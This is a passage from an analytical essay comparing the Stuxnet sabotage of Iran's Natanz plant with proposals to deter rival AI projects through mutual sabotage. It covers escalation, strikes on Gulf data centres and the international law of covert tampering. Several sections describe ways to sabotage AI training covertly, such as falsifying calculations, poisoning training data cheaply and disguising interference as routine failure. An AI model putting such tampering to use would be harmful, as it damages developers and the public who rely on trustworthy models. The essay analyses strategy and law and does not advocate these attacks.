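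Anderson and Sadjadpour found that Iran's disruptive attacks were mostly restrained and made in response to similar attacks. They became less frequent after the 2015 nuclear deal, although hackers struck Saudi Arabia with a new version of Shamoon in late 2016. The decline suggests that Iran was responding to the state of the whole conflict, in which Stuxnet was one grievance among several. If Iran had wanted revenge only for Stuxnet, the deal should have made little difference.

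### More enrichment and the 2021 explosion at Natanz

Iran's enrichment programme grew despite Stuxnet. In February 2010, just after its heaviest recorded centrifuge losses, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent. By the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, it had about 19,000 centrifuges at its two enrichment plants, more than twice the number at Natanz in late 2009. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and removed about two thirds of the installed machines, a far larger cut than anyone has attributed to the malware. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

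Sabotage continued in cruder forms. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment plant there and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, and Israeli media attributed the attack to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but Israel did not officially claim it. Early reports described a cyberattack, while later ones described a bomb smuggled into the plant.

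Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet, and the IAEA soon confirmed that it had started. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the attack. This is a much clearer link between sabotage and escalation than any in the Stuxnet case. Still, Iran was negotiating with world powers in Vienna that month, which gave it other reasons to strengthen its position, and it might have taken the same step later under another pretext.

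The explosion also made inspectors' work harder. Diplomats told Reuters in July 2021 that Iran had been citing security to restrict the agency's access to Natanz since the attack. Iran had already withdrawn some of the agency's monitoring rights that February, under a law its parliament passed after the killing of its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In June 2021 another act of sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts and damaged the agency's cameras there. Iran took the cameras down and did not let inspectors replace them until December.

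In 2009 and 2010, by contrast, inspectors had kept counting centrifuges. If a state responds to sabotage by limiting inspections, the attacker may slow the programme but lose track of its progress.

By April 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (2025) rated the threat from Iran's programme as "Extreme Danger", with a higher score than in February 2024. The score reflects Iran's hostile intentions and its capabilities, not just enrichment. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked that June.

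### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*, which is sympathetic to Israel, the campaign lasted twelve days, killed military commanders and nuclear scientists, and severely damaged several nuclear sites. The United States joined the campaign on 21 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with B-2 bombers. Iranian missiles killed 31 people in Israel.

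Bombing disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment far more than Stuxnet had. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* concluded that the strikes had "decimated" the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and that Iran had made no significant effort to restore the main sites. According to the Arms Control Association, the U.S. intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment also gave no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment.

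A second war began anyway on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched joint strikes on Iran. They cited Iranian threats and a lack of progress in nuclear talks, according to a British government note in Free Movement's *Iran country policy and information notes* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* objected that Trump had presented no evidence of a weapons effort. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said on 2 March that the agency saw no structured programme to build nuclear weapons in Iran.

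Israel appears to have hit the entrances to the underground plant at Natanz and a site where Iran was burying a chamber possibly meant for testing explosives. According to Prothom Alo's *Tehran reports strike on nuclear plant*, Iran's atomic energy organisation said a strike on the Natanz complex had released no nuclear material. Iran retaliated across the region, including against data centres in the Gulf. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) collected reports of missiles and drones still flying that day.

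These attacks also left inspectors knowing less. On 10 or 11 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and the agency sent a team. The Israeli attack forced the inspectors to evacuate, and in March 2026 Grossi said that the agency still did not know the facility's status (Michigan Public, 2026). The agency relied on satellite images to assess the June 2025 damage at Natanz.

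When the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, the public knew at once who was responsible. On 27 June the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to require congressional approval for further attacks. Congress held no such vote on Olympic Games, since the government had never acknowledged it.

### Did sabotage replace war or postpone it?

American officials told Sanger that one purpose of Olympic Games was to keep Israel from bombing Iran. Israel did not openly bomb Iran's nuclear sites until about 18 years after the malware reportedly reached Natanz. Defenders of the operation can cite the delay, though critics can reply that the bombing still happened.

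The defender has to explain how the operation could have had such a lasting effect. The physical damage can't explain it, since the inspectors' counts suggest a delay of a few months at most. Any lasting effect must have been political. For instance, the operation may have persuaded Israeli leaders between 2008 and 2012 that they could safely wait, which is reportedly what the Americans intended.

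But Israel had other reasons to wait. In 2008 Bush turned down its request for bunker-busting bombs, and without them a raid on underground halls was much less likely to succeed. Sanctions were growing. Rouhani won the Iranian presidency in 2013 on a promise to repair the economy by settling the nuclear dispute. An interim agreement followed that November, and the full deal lasted until Trump withdrew from it. Each of these could have delayed a war even without Stuxnet.

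The critic has a similar problem, because much had changed by June 2025 that had nothing to do with sabotage. Hamas had attacked Israel in October 2023, and over the following year Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defences. Iran had also built up a stock of highly enriched uranium after the nuclear deal collapsed. A war fought under those conditions does not show that the 2009 sabotage failed or that it only delayed the war.

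Sabotage may also have made war more likely. The explosion of April 2021 prompted Iran to start enriching uranium to 60 percent, or at least gave it an excuse to, and the resulting stockpile later became part of the case for bombing. Years of secret access to Iranian sites may also have helped the attackers choose targets. An earlier operation could still have delayed Iran's nuclear program.

The order of events cannot show which of these accounts is right, because Iran's programme has only one history and no comparable country escaped sabotage. North Korea comes closest. The reported sabotage there failed, the country built nuclear weapons, and no one has bombed its nuclear sites. But it had tested its first bomb in 2006, before the reported attempt, and it could threaten Seoul with artillery, so its case is weak evidence of what would have happened in Iran.

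Records of Israeli cabinet discussions between 2008 and 2012 would be better evidence. If ministers had a strike ready and postponed it because they believed the centrifuges were failing, there would be a strong case that Olympic Games delayed it. If they held back because Washington refused to help or their own generals objected, the operation would deserve little of the credit.

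## Whether the case carries over to AI data centres

A much-debated theory of AI strategy relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain major powers, although nobody can show that sabotage kept the peace over Iran. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that could give its owner overwhelming power, and argues that this prospect can deter governments from attempting one. It calls the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

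### The argument for mutual sabotage

The theory is about superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear forces.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would also endanger its rivals, so they have reason to fear the project whether or not it goes to plan.
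3. Rivals can disrupt the project fairly easily, because it depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
4. Rivals will therefore disrupt it before it succeeds, and a government that expects this will hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold overall, they would fit a decade of development into a year, and a lead of a few months could become decisive.

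The paper arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper uses Stuxnet as its example of covert sabotage, but gives it only one sentence, which states its aim and not its results.

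The comparison works well for concealment. Routine breakage helped hide the sabotage at Natanz, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training runs offer similar cover because their results are hard to predict even without interference.

But hiding the sabotage is a problem for deterrence. The theory requires both sides to know that the other is ready to attack, whereas the planners of Olympic Games hoped Iran would never suspect an attack. A government that blames bad luck for a failed training run will try again. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it cannot tell who was responsible. That is plausible for a state that knows it was attacked, but not for one that never finds out. Covert sabotage can therefore slow a project, but it can deter a state only if that state notices the attacks or at least expects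 them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other, build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections. They would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fortification would work anyway. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time until states can verify each other's promises.

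### Natanz and AI data centres compared

Critics have mostly tested MAIM against nuclear deterrence. The comparison with Natanz is more useful for judging whether covert sabotage would work.

| Feature | Natanz, around 2009 | AI data centres of a major power |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | One main enrichment plant | Dozens to hundreds of targets, depending on the estimate |
| Replaceability | Iran made centrifuges faster than they broke and had thousands standing idle | Few factories make the best chips, but each year adds more capacity than the last |
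| Knowledge of the target | Attackers needed the plant's detailed layout and real centrifuges for tests | Much of the hardware is on sale, but it varies between operators, and their methods are often secret |
| Visibility of failure | Machines broke routinely, and false readings deceived the operators; inspectors saw the gaps | Developers watch training closely; outsiders see little |
| Civilian use | Officially a source of reactor fuel, with no customers depending on it | The same buildings may serve banks, businesses and the public |
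| Ability to retaliate | Limited, and without nuclear weapons | The United States and China have nuclear weapons and strong cyber forces |

Most of these differences make the saboteur's job harder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training. If they notice interference, they can go back to the last good saved copy and lose only the work done since then. Iran had no comparable way to recover a broken centrifuge. The saboteur's best hope is damage that nobody notices, so Fast16, which falsified calculations, is a closer precedent than Stuxnet.

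MIRI also cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. That roughly matches the estimated losses at Natanz, although some of those machines would have broken anyway. MIRI expects attacks on AI hardware to be similarly limited, because several organisations operate different kinds of equipment and could cut the power once they noticed something wrong. One operation against one plant is weak evidence for this forecast, but it counts against the assumption that a skilled attacker can disable most of a target.

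Advanced AI chips would be harder to replace than Iran's centrifuges were, which favours the saboteur. Iran had centrifuges to spare, but AI developers have no such surplus of chips, so losing a few thousand could hurt them more. But any advantage this gives the attacker shrinks as the victim's total capacity grows.

### Seeing a rival's progress

At Natanz, inspectors counted cascades every quarter, and the level of enrichment gave a rough measure of how far Iran was from weapon-grade uranium. AI has no comparable measure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the things a foreign government can most easily count, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress because new algorithms can matter as much. The essay's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released a model that had needed far less infrastructure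 than its American rivals, and senior US officials said they were surprised.

A government relying on such evidence might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack without cause. It might also miss a real breakthrough. AI Frontiers adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to respond, that many laboratories would need watching, and that the necessary spying could provoke a crisis. Spying on a rival's progress towards superintelligence may also reveal how to build it.

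Deciding what should trigger an attack is also hard. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state can advance in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. MIRI makes the same objection and adds that models often gain abilities after training that their developers did not foresee. It also considers the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

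Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a recognisable red line. They say most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also say red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly where the limit is. They argue that poor observability would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

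The last reply is only partly convincing. Poor information is always dangerous, but more so when governments have promised to attack based on it. The power grid is also an easier case, because a national blackout is obvious to everyone, while the shift from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them could happen gradually inside a company. Even with inspectors in Iran, intelligence agencies disagreed about whether its weapons work was continuing.

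Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, that the theory also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage. They think visibility is probably high now, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

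### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which leads a rival to expect its project to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leads it to expect so much harm that even success would not be worth it. MIRI interprets the main MAIM threat as denial and doubts that sabotage can achieve it. If attacks only cause delay, a state that believes its survival is at stake will continue despite the delay. The attacker would then have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which means moving toward war.

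The MIRI essay describes this happening in tabletop exercises, where people play governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace. Espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes did not stop AI development in any of the exercises the author had seen. The author admits that this is a limited sample, and players in a game risk much less than real leaders do.

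Three researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, also argued that a state may as well carry on with its project despite the threat, since it would lose no more if a rival destroyed the project than if it gave the project up. One of the three, Mazarr, returned to the subject after Hendrycks and Khoja had answered their critics. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a state could defeat the threat by reaching superintelligence before the attack came.

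According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, if it knew those would draw the harshest response. And if it ignored repeated warnings and limited attacks, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing and exposing a bid for dominance is less than the original theory predicted. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect that most states facing such a response would not make the attempt.

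"Superintelligence Strategy" compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That history supports the paper's prediction that states will attack a rival's project, but it offers little evidence that the threat of sabotage deters a state from continuing. Iran kept adding centrifuges after it learned of the sabotage, and accepted limits only in a negotiated deal. Iran also had no way to disable an American nuclear programme, so it is hard to know from this case how two equally vulnerable states would behave.

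### The risk of escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some covert attacks to disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". Olympic Games gives this claim some support. Iran's known responses to attacks in those years, such as its attacks on American banks, were costly but did not lead to war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it did not immediately understand what had happened at Natanz.

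An attack by one nuclear power on another would be far more dangerous than Stuxnet was. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If so, their threat to sabotage an American project would be empty, because the United States could deter them from carrying it out.

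Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with growing suspicion because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the nuclear analogy backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither had much to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage threats and in one where the United States races ahead with a national project. They rate it lower under the present approach of light regulation.

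Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the pursuit of superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least make those attacks less likely to be misread. They reply to RAND's complaint that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive" by saying that sabotage is self-defence against the real aggression, which is seeking total dominance. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes.

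The two sides also disagree about how AI will develop. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one state absolute power. He therefore proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States keep up in AI while making its society and its data centres harder to disrupt. If he is right about the pace, neither country has much reason to strike. If an intelligence recursion can turn a short lead into a decisive one, the two countries would be most tempted to break their promises when keeping them mattered most.

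### How long physical strikes would delay a rival

Critics and defenders of MAIM both make claims about delay, and one quantitative model from 2026 tries to measure it. It covers physical attacks on American or Chinese computing capacity and has four main inputs:

- the amount of computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability;
- a forecast of how many chips each country will have and how many sites will hold them;
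- a forecast of how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computation needed;
- the scale of the attack, including whether it also hits chip factories and whether it continues.

The model then calculates how long the attack would delay the country in reaching the chosen level of AI. The delay is roughly one to five years, depending on the scenario. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

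In the model, losing even 90 percent of today's data centre capacity would matter little in the long run, because countries are adding capacity so fast. As an illustration, suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity and plans to double it every year, to 200 and then 400. An attack destroys 90 units, but the country still adds the planned 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second. It is about 10 months behind schedule after one year, with 110 units, but only about 4 months behind after two, with 310.

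Attacks on chip factories delay progress much more than attacks on data centres, since they reduce future capacity. They work best early, before the victim has most of the chips it needs, but that is also when governments have the least evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify them. Attacking both data centres and factories makes the delay last longer without greatly increasing its peak. Only continuing attacks on new data centres are much more effective, and those would amount to a long war.

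The victim can also recover by concentrating its remaining chips in its leading AI company. In the model, the government might give that company 90 percent of the surviving capacity, and the company would use all of it for research and development. If the company had held a fifth of the country's chips before an attack that destroyed 80 percent of them, it would now have 18 percent of the original total, almost as much as before. After a smaller attack it could have more than it started with, so an attack meant to slow a rival's leading project might speed it up.

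Even a limited campaign would have to strike several dozen sites. According to the model, China would probably find this harder than the United States would, because American capacity is larger and Chinese forces are less able to reach it. China also relies on imported chips, so destroying the factories that supply American companies would hurt its own AI projects.

The estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of AI progress. If algorithms improve more slowly than the model assumes, losing chips will cause a longer delay. The model also assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned rate, though private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy has shown it can destroy. Estimates of the delay at Natanz depend on the same kind of assumption.

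The model does not cover covert sabotage. A hidden attack would probably disable far fewer chips than a missile strike, since widespread failures would reveal the sabotage. It would also be less likely to prompt a government to pool its remaining chips. The model's range of one to five years therefore does not apply to an operation like Olympic Games.

### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

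Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, though not to stop an AI project. It launched drones at facilities owned by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Several news outlets called the attack the first retaliation of its kind, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*.

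AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that a failure in one zone does not bring down the whole region. The attacks damaged more than one zone in each country. The table relies on AWS statements in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

| Location | Damage | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
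| United Arab Emirates | Direct hits on two facilities in March | One of three zones beyond recovery; work continuing on the other two |
| Bahrain | A drone strike near one facility in March; disruption to a second zone in April | The whole region unavailable; next update due in early 2027 |

The Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first attacks, and that Iranian state media claimed the site had been "destroyed". This strike may have caused the April damage, or it may have been a separate attack.

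The drones started fires and damaged buildings, and the authorities cut the power. Water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banking apps and other financial services went down. More than six months later, AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports permanent data losses in both countries.

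Most customers recovered long before the data centres were repaired. After the March attack, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move, and most did before the region failed in April. Others restored their services elsewhere from backups. The time it takes to repair a data centre is therefore a poor measure of how long its users are disrupted. An AI developer with spare capacity in another country might also resume work quickly, although few sites have enough linked chips for a large training run.

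The damaged sites were cloud facilities, and AI data centres are usually much larger. The Wall Street Journal says that their size makes them easier targets and that they cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. Joe Dominguez, head of the US power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. The attacks support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that data centres are hard to defend, at least within drone range of an enemy.

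So far the danger has changed plans more than it has stopped them. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the region had generally continued, despite sharply higher insurance costs. But the Emirates were considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, and officials had discussed building underground. OpenAI, the campus's intended first tenant, had still not signed a lease in September, according to The Wall Street Journal. Mazarr recommends dispersal and protection. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such measures could weaken deterrence, although their concern is with projects that seek AI dominance.

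Iran has also tried to gain leverage by threatening further attacks. In late March its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies it might target. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and investors in the region against supporting AI or data companies that help its enemies. These threats are closer to open deterrence than anything in Olympic Games, but Iran was trying to stop support for military action against it, not the development of superintelligence.

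### Open attacks in war and secret attacks in peace

Iran's drone strikes on Gulf data centres show that data centres are physically vulnerable, but they are not evidence that a state could ruin a training run without being noticed. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to weigh the risk of starting a war, and it had no need to hide its role. A government considering secret sabotage in peacetime would have to weigh that risk, and its plan would fail if the victim quickly recognised the attack. Iran needed little more than a building's location, whereas covert tampering would require access to a rival's systems, knowledge of how they worked and a way to make the damage look accidental.

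In April 2025, MIRI asked why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting chip exports. They may not have felt threatened enough. Mazarr later thought that American officials believed they were ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as building the best model. Governments may also have lacked the necessary access, or held back for fear of retaliation.

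Sabotage may also have already taken place without anyone outside noticing. After Fast16, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A company whose training run failed might not suspect an attack, and if it did, it might keep quiet to avoid worrying investors. No international inspectors count failed training runs the way the IAEA counted disconnected cascades at Natanz.

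## How international law treats covert sabotage

International lawyers ask whether a state's action was a prohibited intervention, a use of force or an armed attack. The answer determines whether the state broke the law and how the victim may respond. News coverage often called Stuxnet an act of war, but lawyers do not use that concept to judge whether state violence is legal, as Fidler explained in *Was Stuxnet an Act of War?* (2011).

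### Three thresholds

A state commits a *prohibited intervention* when it coerces another state over something that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Falsifying a foreign election count would qualify, but reading a foreign ministry's email normally would not, because it involves no coercion.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the *use of force* against another state. The exceptions are the other state's consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence. The Charter does not define force. Michael Schmitt, a law professor whose handbooks on cyber operations many governments' lawyers use, describes the usual test in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* (2022). Lawyers compare the "scale and effects" of a cyber operation with those of conventional attacks, so software that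 burns out a generator is treated like a bomb that does the same damage. If nothing breaks, they weigh factors such as the severity, immediacy and directness of the harm. Norway has said that digital sabotage of a country's banks might count as force if it caused widespread economic damage.

An *armed attack* entitles the victim to use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Most states and the International Court of Justice reserve the term for the gravest uses of force, so a country can suffer illegal force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States disagrees and treats every illegal use of force as an armed attack. Schmitt finds the US position harder to support.

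### Applying them to Stuxnet

The best-known legal assessment of Stuxnet comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 handbook on the law of cyber warfare that twenty researchers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Schmitt, the lead author, told The Washington Times (2013) that they unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force, since the manual treats damage to objects as unambiguously a use of force. They could not agree on whether the damage was severe enough to count as an armed attack. Their view assumes that Stuxnet broke centrifuges, which is likely but unproven.

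James Lewis, a scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the manual was "way ahead of practice". He told The Washington Times that cyberattacks would generally not be acts of force, and pointed out that NATO's mutual defence clause was not triggered when attackers crippled Estonian networks in 2007. But nobody reported wrecked machinery in Estonia, so the example is of little help in judging the attack on Natanz.

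The dispute over whether Stuxnet was an armed attack mattered because, if it was, Iran could in principle have answered with force. By the United States' own reading of the law, Iran gained a right of self-defence if the American operation at Natanz was an illegal use of force. Iran would still have had to show that force was necessary to stop further attacks, which is difficult for a country that learns of the sabotage months later.

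Whether Stuxnet was also a prohibited intervention depends on whether it was coercive. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, considered such attacks at least a violation of sovereignty, and an intervention if the attacker meant to coerce. Slowing a programme to gain time for sanctions and diplomacy looks coercive. The attackers could reply that enrichment was no longer a matter for Iran alone, because the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop in 2006.

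The states behind Stuxnet could also have claimed self-defence, but that claim required an actual or imminent armed attack by Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and intelligence agencies disagreed about how soon it could build one. The IAEA General Conference has resolved that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. The resolution would help Iran only if Stuxnet was an armed attack and Natanz was a peaceful facility, and both points are in dispute.

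Another possible defence was that Stuxnet was a *countermeasure*, an otherwise illegal act by which an injured state tries to make another state stop breaking the law. Roscini objected that nobody had conclusively shown that Iran was building a weapon in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran had clearly defied the Security Council's resolutions on enrichment, but that breach did not specially affect any one country, so neither the United States nor Israel could easily claim to be the injured state. He also doubted that governments could take countermeasures on their own once the Council had imposed sanctions. The majority view is also that countermeasures may not involve force. Roscini concluded that the rules are no more lenient for an attacker who uses software or aims to prevent proliferation.

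### Why silence leaves the law undeveloped

No government has tested these arguments. American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024) that many people call Stuxnet a use of force but that no state has.

Much of international law is custom, which develops from what states do and from their stated belief that the law requires or permits it. The United States and Israel did not admit to the operation, so they never had to defend it. Iran said software had harmed some of its centrifuges, but it made no formal claim that would have forced other governments to take sides. It may have wanted to hide the extent of the damage or to avoid pressure to retaliate. Iran openly blamed Israel for the 2021 explosion at Natanz, but even then Israel did not claim responsibility, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

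Legal experts can't fill the gap. "States make law, not scholars," Schmitt said. The manual's expanded 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, warns that it is not an official document and that its experts wrote in a personal capacity. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), a review of eleven later cyber operations, found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules. Some governments also showed little interest in making the law more certain, and countries that conduct such operations have a reason to prefer vague rules.

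Secrecy does not make sabotage legal. The International Court of Justice has held that a state weakens a customary rule by breaking it only if the state also claims a right to do so. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) applies this to governments that deny hacking, which leave the rule intact by denying it. Stuxnet therefore left the ban on force as strong as before, but it did not clarify how the ban applies to the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges.

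Since then, states have developed the law mostly through general statements. Australia, Canada, Germany and others have adopted the scale-and-effects test. As of 2022, most countries had not said where they would set either threshold.

### Tampering with a rival's AI

Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development by corrupting the data that models learn from, but did not recommend doing so. They first argued that Chinese AI research is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States cannot justify sabotage as self-defence. They also argued that the research is not usually a prohibited intervention in American affairs, a violation that might have permitted countermeasures.

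The United States would therefore need a method that breaks no rule to begin with, and they think some tampering would qualify. Corrupting data would probably not count as force. It would be an intervention only if the saboteur meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected right, which depends on the case. As with espionage, they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could stay below every legal threshold.

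Hendrycks and Khoja, who justify sabotage under MAIM as self-defence, write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Even if governments came to share that view, the legal test would still be whether an armed attack was under way or imminent, and a training run does not meet that test on any ordinary reading. Their case would be stronger if an intelligence recursion were weeks from giving one country overwhelming power and that country had threatened to use it. Lawyers have not settled how early a state may act against an attack that has not begun.

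A countermeasure would be even harder to justify against an AI project than against Iran, which had at least accepted a treaty on nuclear weapons and received orders from the Security Council. The International Court of Justice has held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments, and no comparable treaty forbids training a powerful AI model.

Suppose a government secretly alters the calculations in a rival company's training run. The chips keep working, but the model turns out worse than its developers expected, and they lose three months looking for the cause.

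Sabotage that leaves an AI company with a faulty model and three lost months is probably not a use of force, because nothing breaks. France might disagree if the model was for its armed forces, since it has said that penetrating military systems to compromise its defences could count as force. The sabotage is much less likely to be an armed attack. *Cyber operation against the power grid*, a legal scenario from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), treats the lack of destruction as a strong reason not to find an armed attack, although some of the Tallinn Manual experts would make an exception for severe harm to critical infrastructure. Three lost months at one company would hardly meet that standard. The answer could change if the company released the faulty model and it later caused deaths in a hospital or a power plant.

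The hardest question is whether covert sabotage violates the rule against intervention. The saboteur wants to stop a rival state from carrying out its AI policy, which seems coercive. But the developers do not know that anyone is pressuring them, and their government can still order another training run. Kurosaki thinks covert manipulation of training data would fall outside the rule for this reason. Yet if a saboteur ruined every attempt, the government could choose a policy but not carry it out. Repeated sabotage is therefore harder to defend than a single spoiled run, though the essay by Corn and Jensen does not settle how much repetition would violate the rule.

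### The objection from sovereignty

Corn and Jensen assess such tampering under the rules on the use of force and intervention. Many states would also ask whether the saboteur violated the target's sovereignty simply by entering its computers.

Kurosaki describes three positions on sovereignty in cyberspace. The African Union, with 55 member states, and France consider any unauthorised access by a foreign state unlawful, whatever its effects. Most Western states consider it unlawful only if it causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

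Altering the training run is illegal under the strict view from the moment of entry. Its legality is uncertain under the effects test, because it is debatable whether a computer that runs perfectly but produces a bad model has lost functionality. The victim may also be unable to prove any effect for months or years. Under the British view, the alteration is probably lawful. Stuxnet's code turned up on computers in more than 155 countries, and under the strict view each of them could complain of a violation.

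Kurosaki believes customary law is moving toward the strict view, partly because more states now have AI systems to protect. He may be right, but custom also requires consistent practice, and governments still break into foreign networks. The countries with the strongest cyber forces have not accepted a rule that would outlaw much of what their intelligence services do.

His argument permits American tampering, but it would also make it hard to call the same tampering illegal if a foreign agency did it to an American laboratory. Washington has described its AI models as national security assets, and researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the data behind major models for as little as $60.

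### Destroying a data centre that others share

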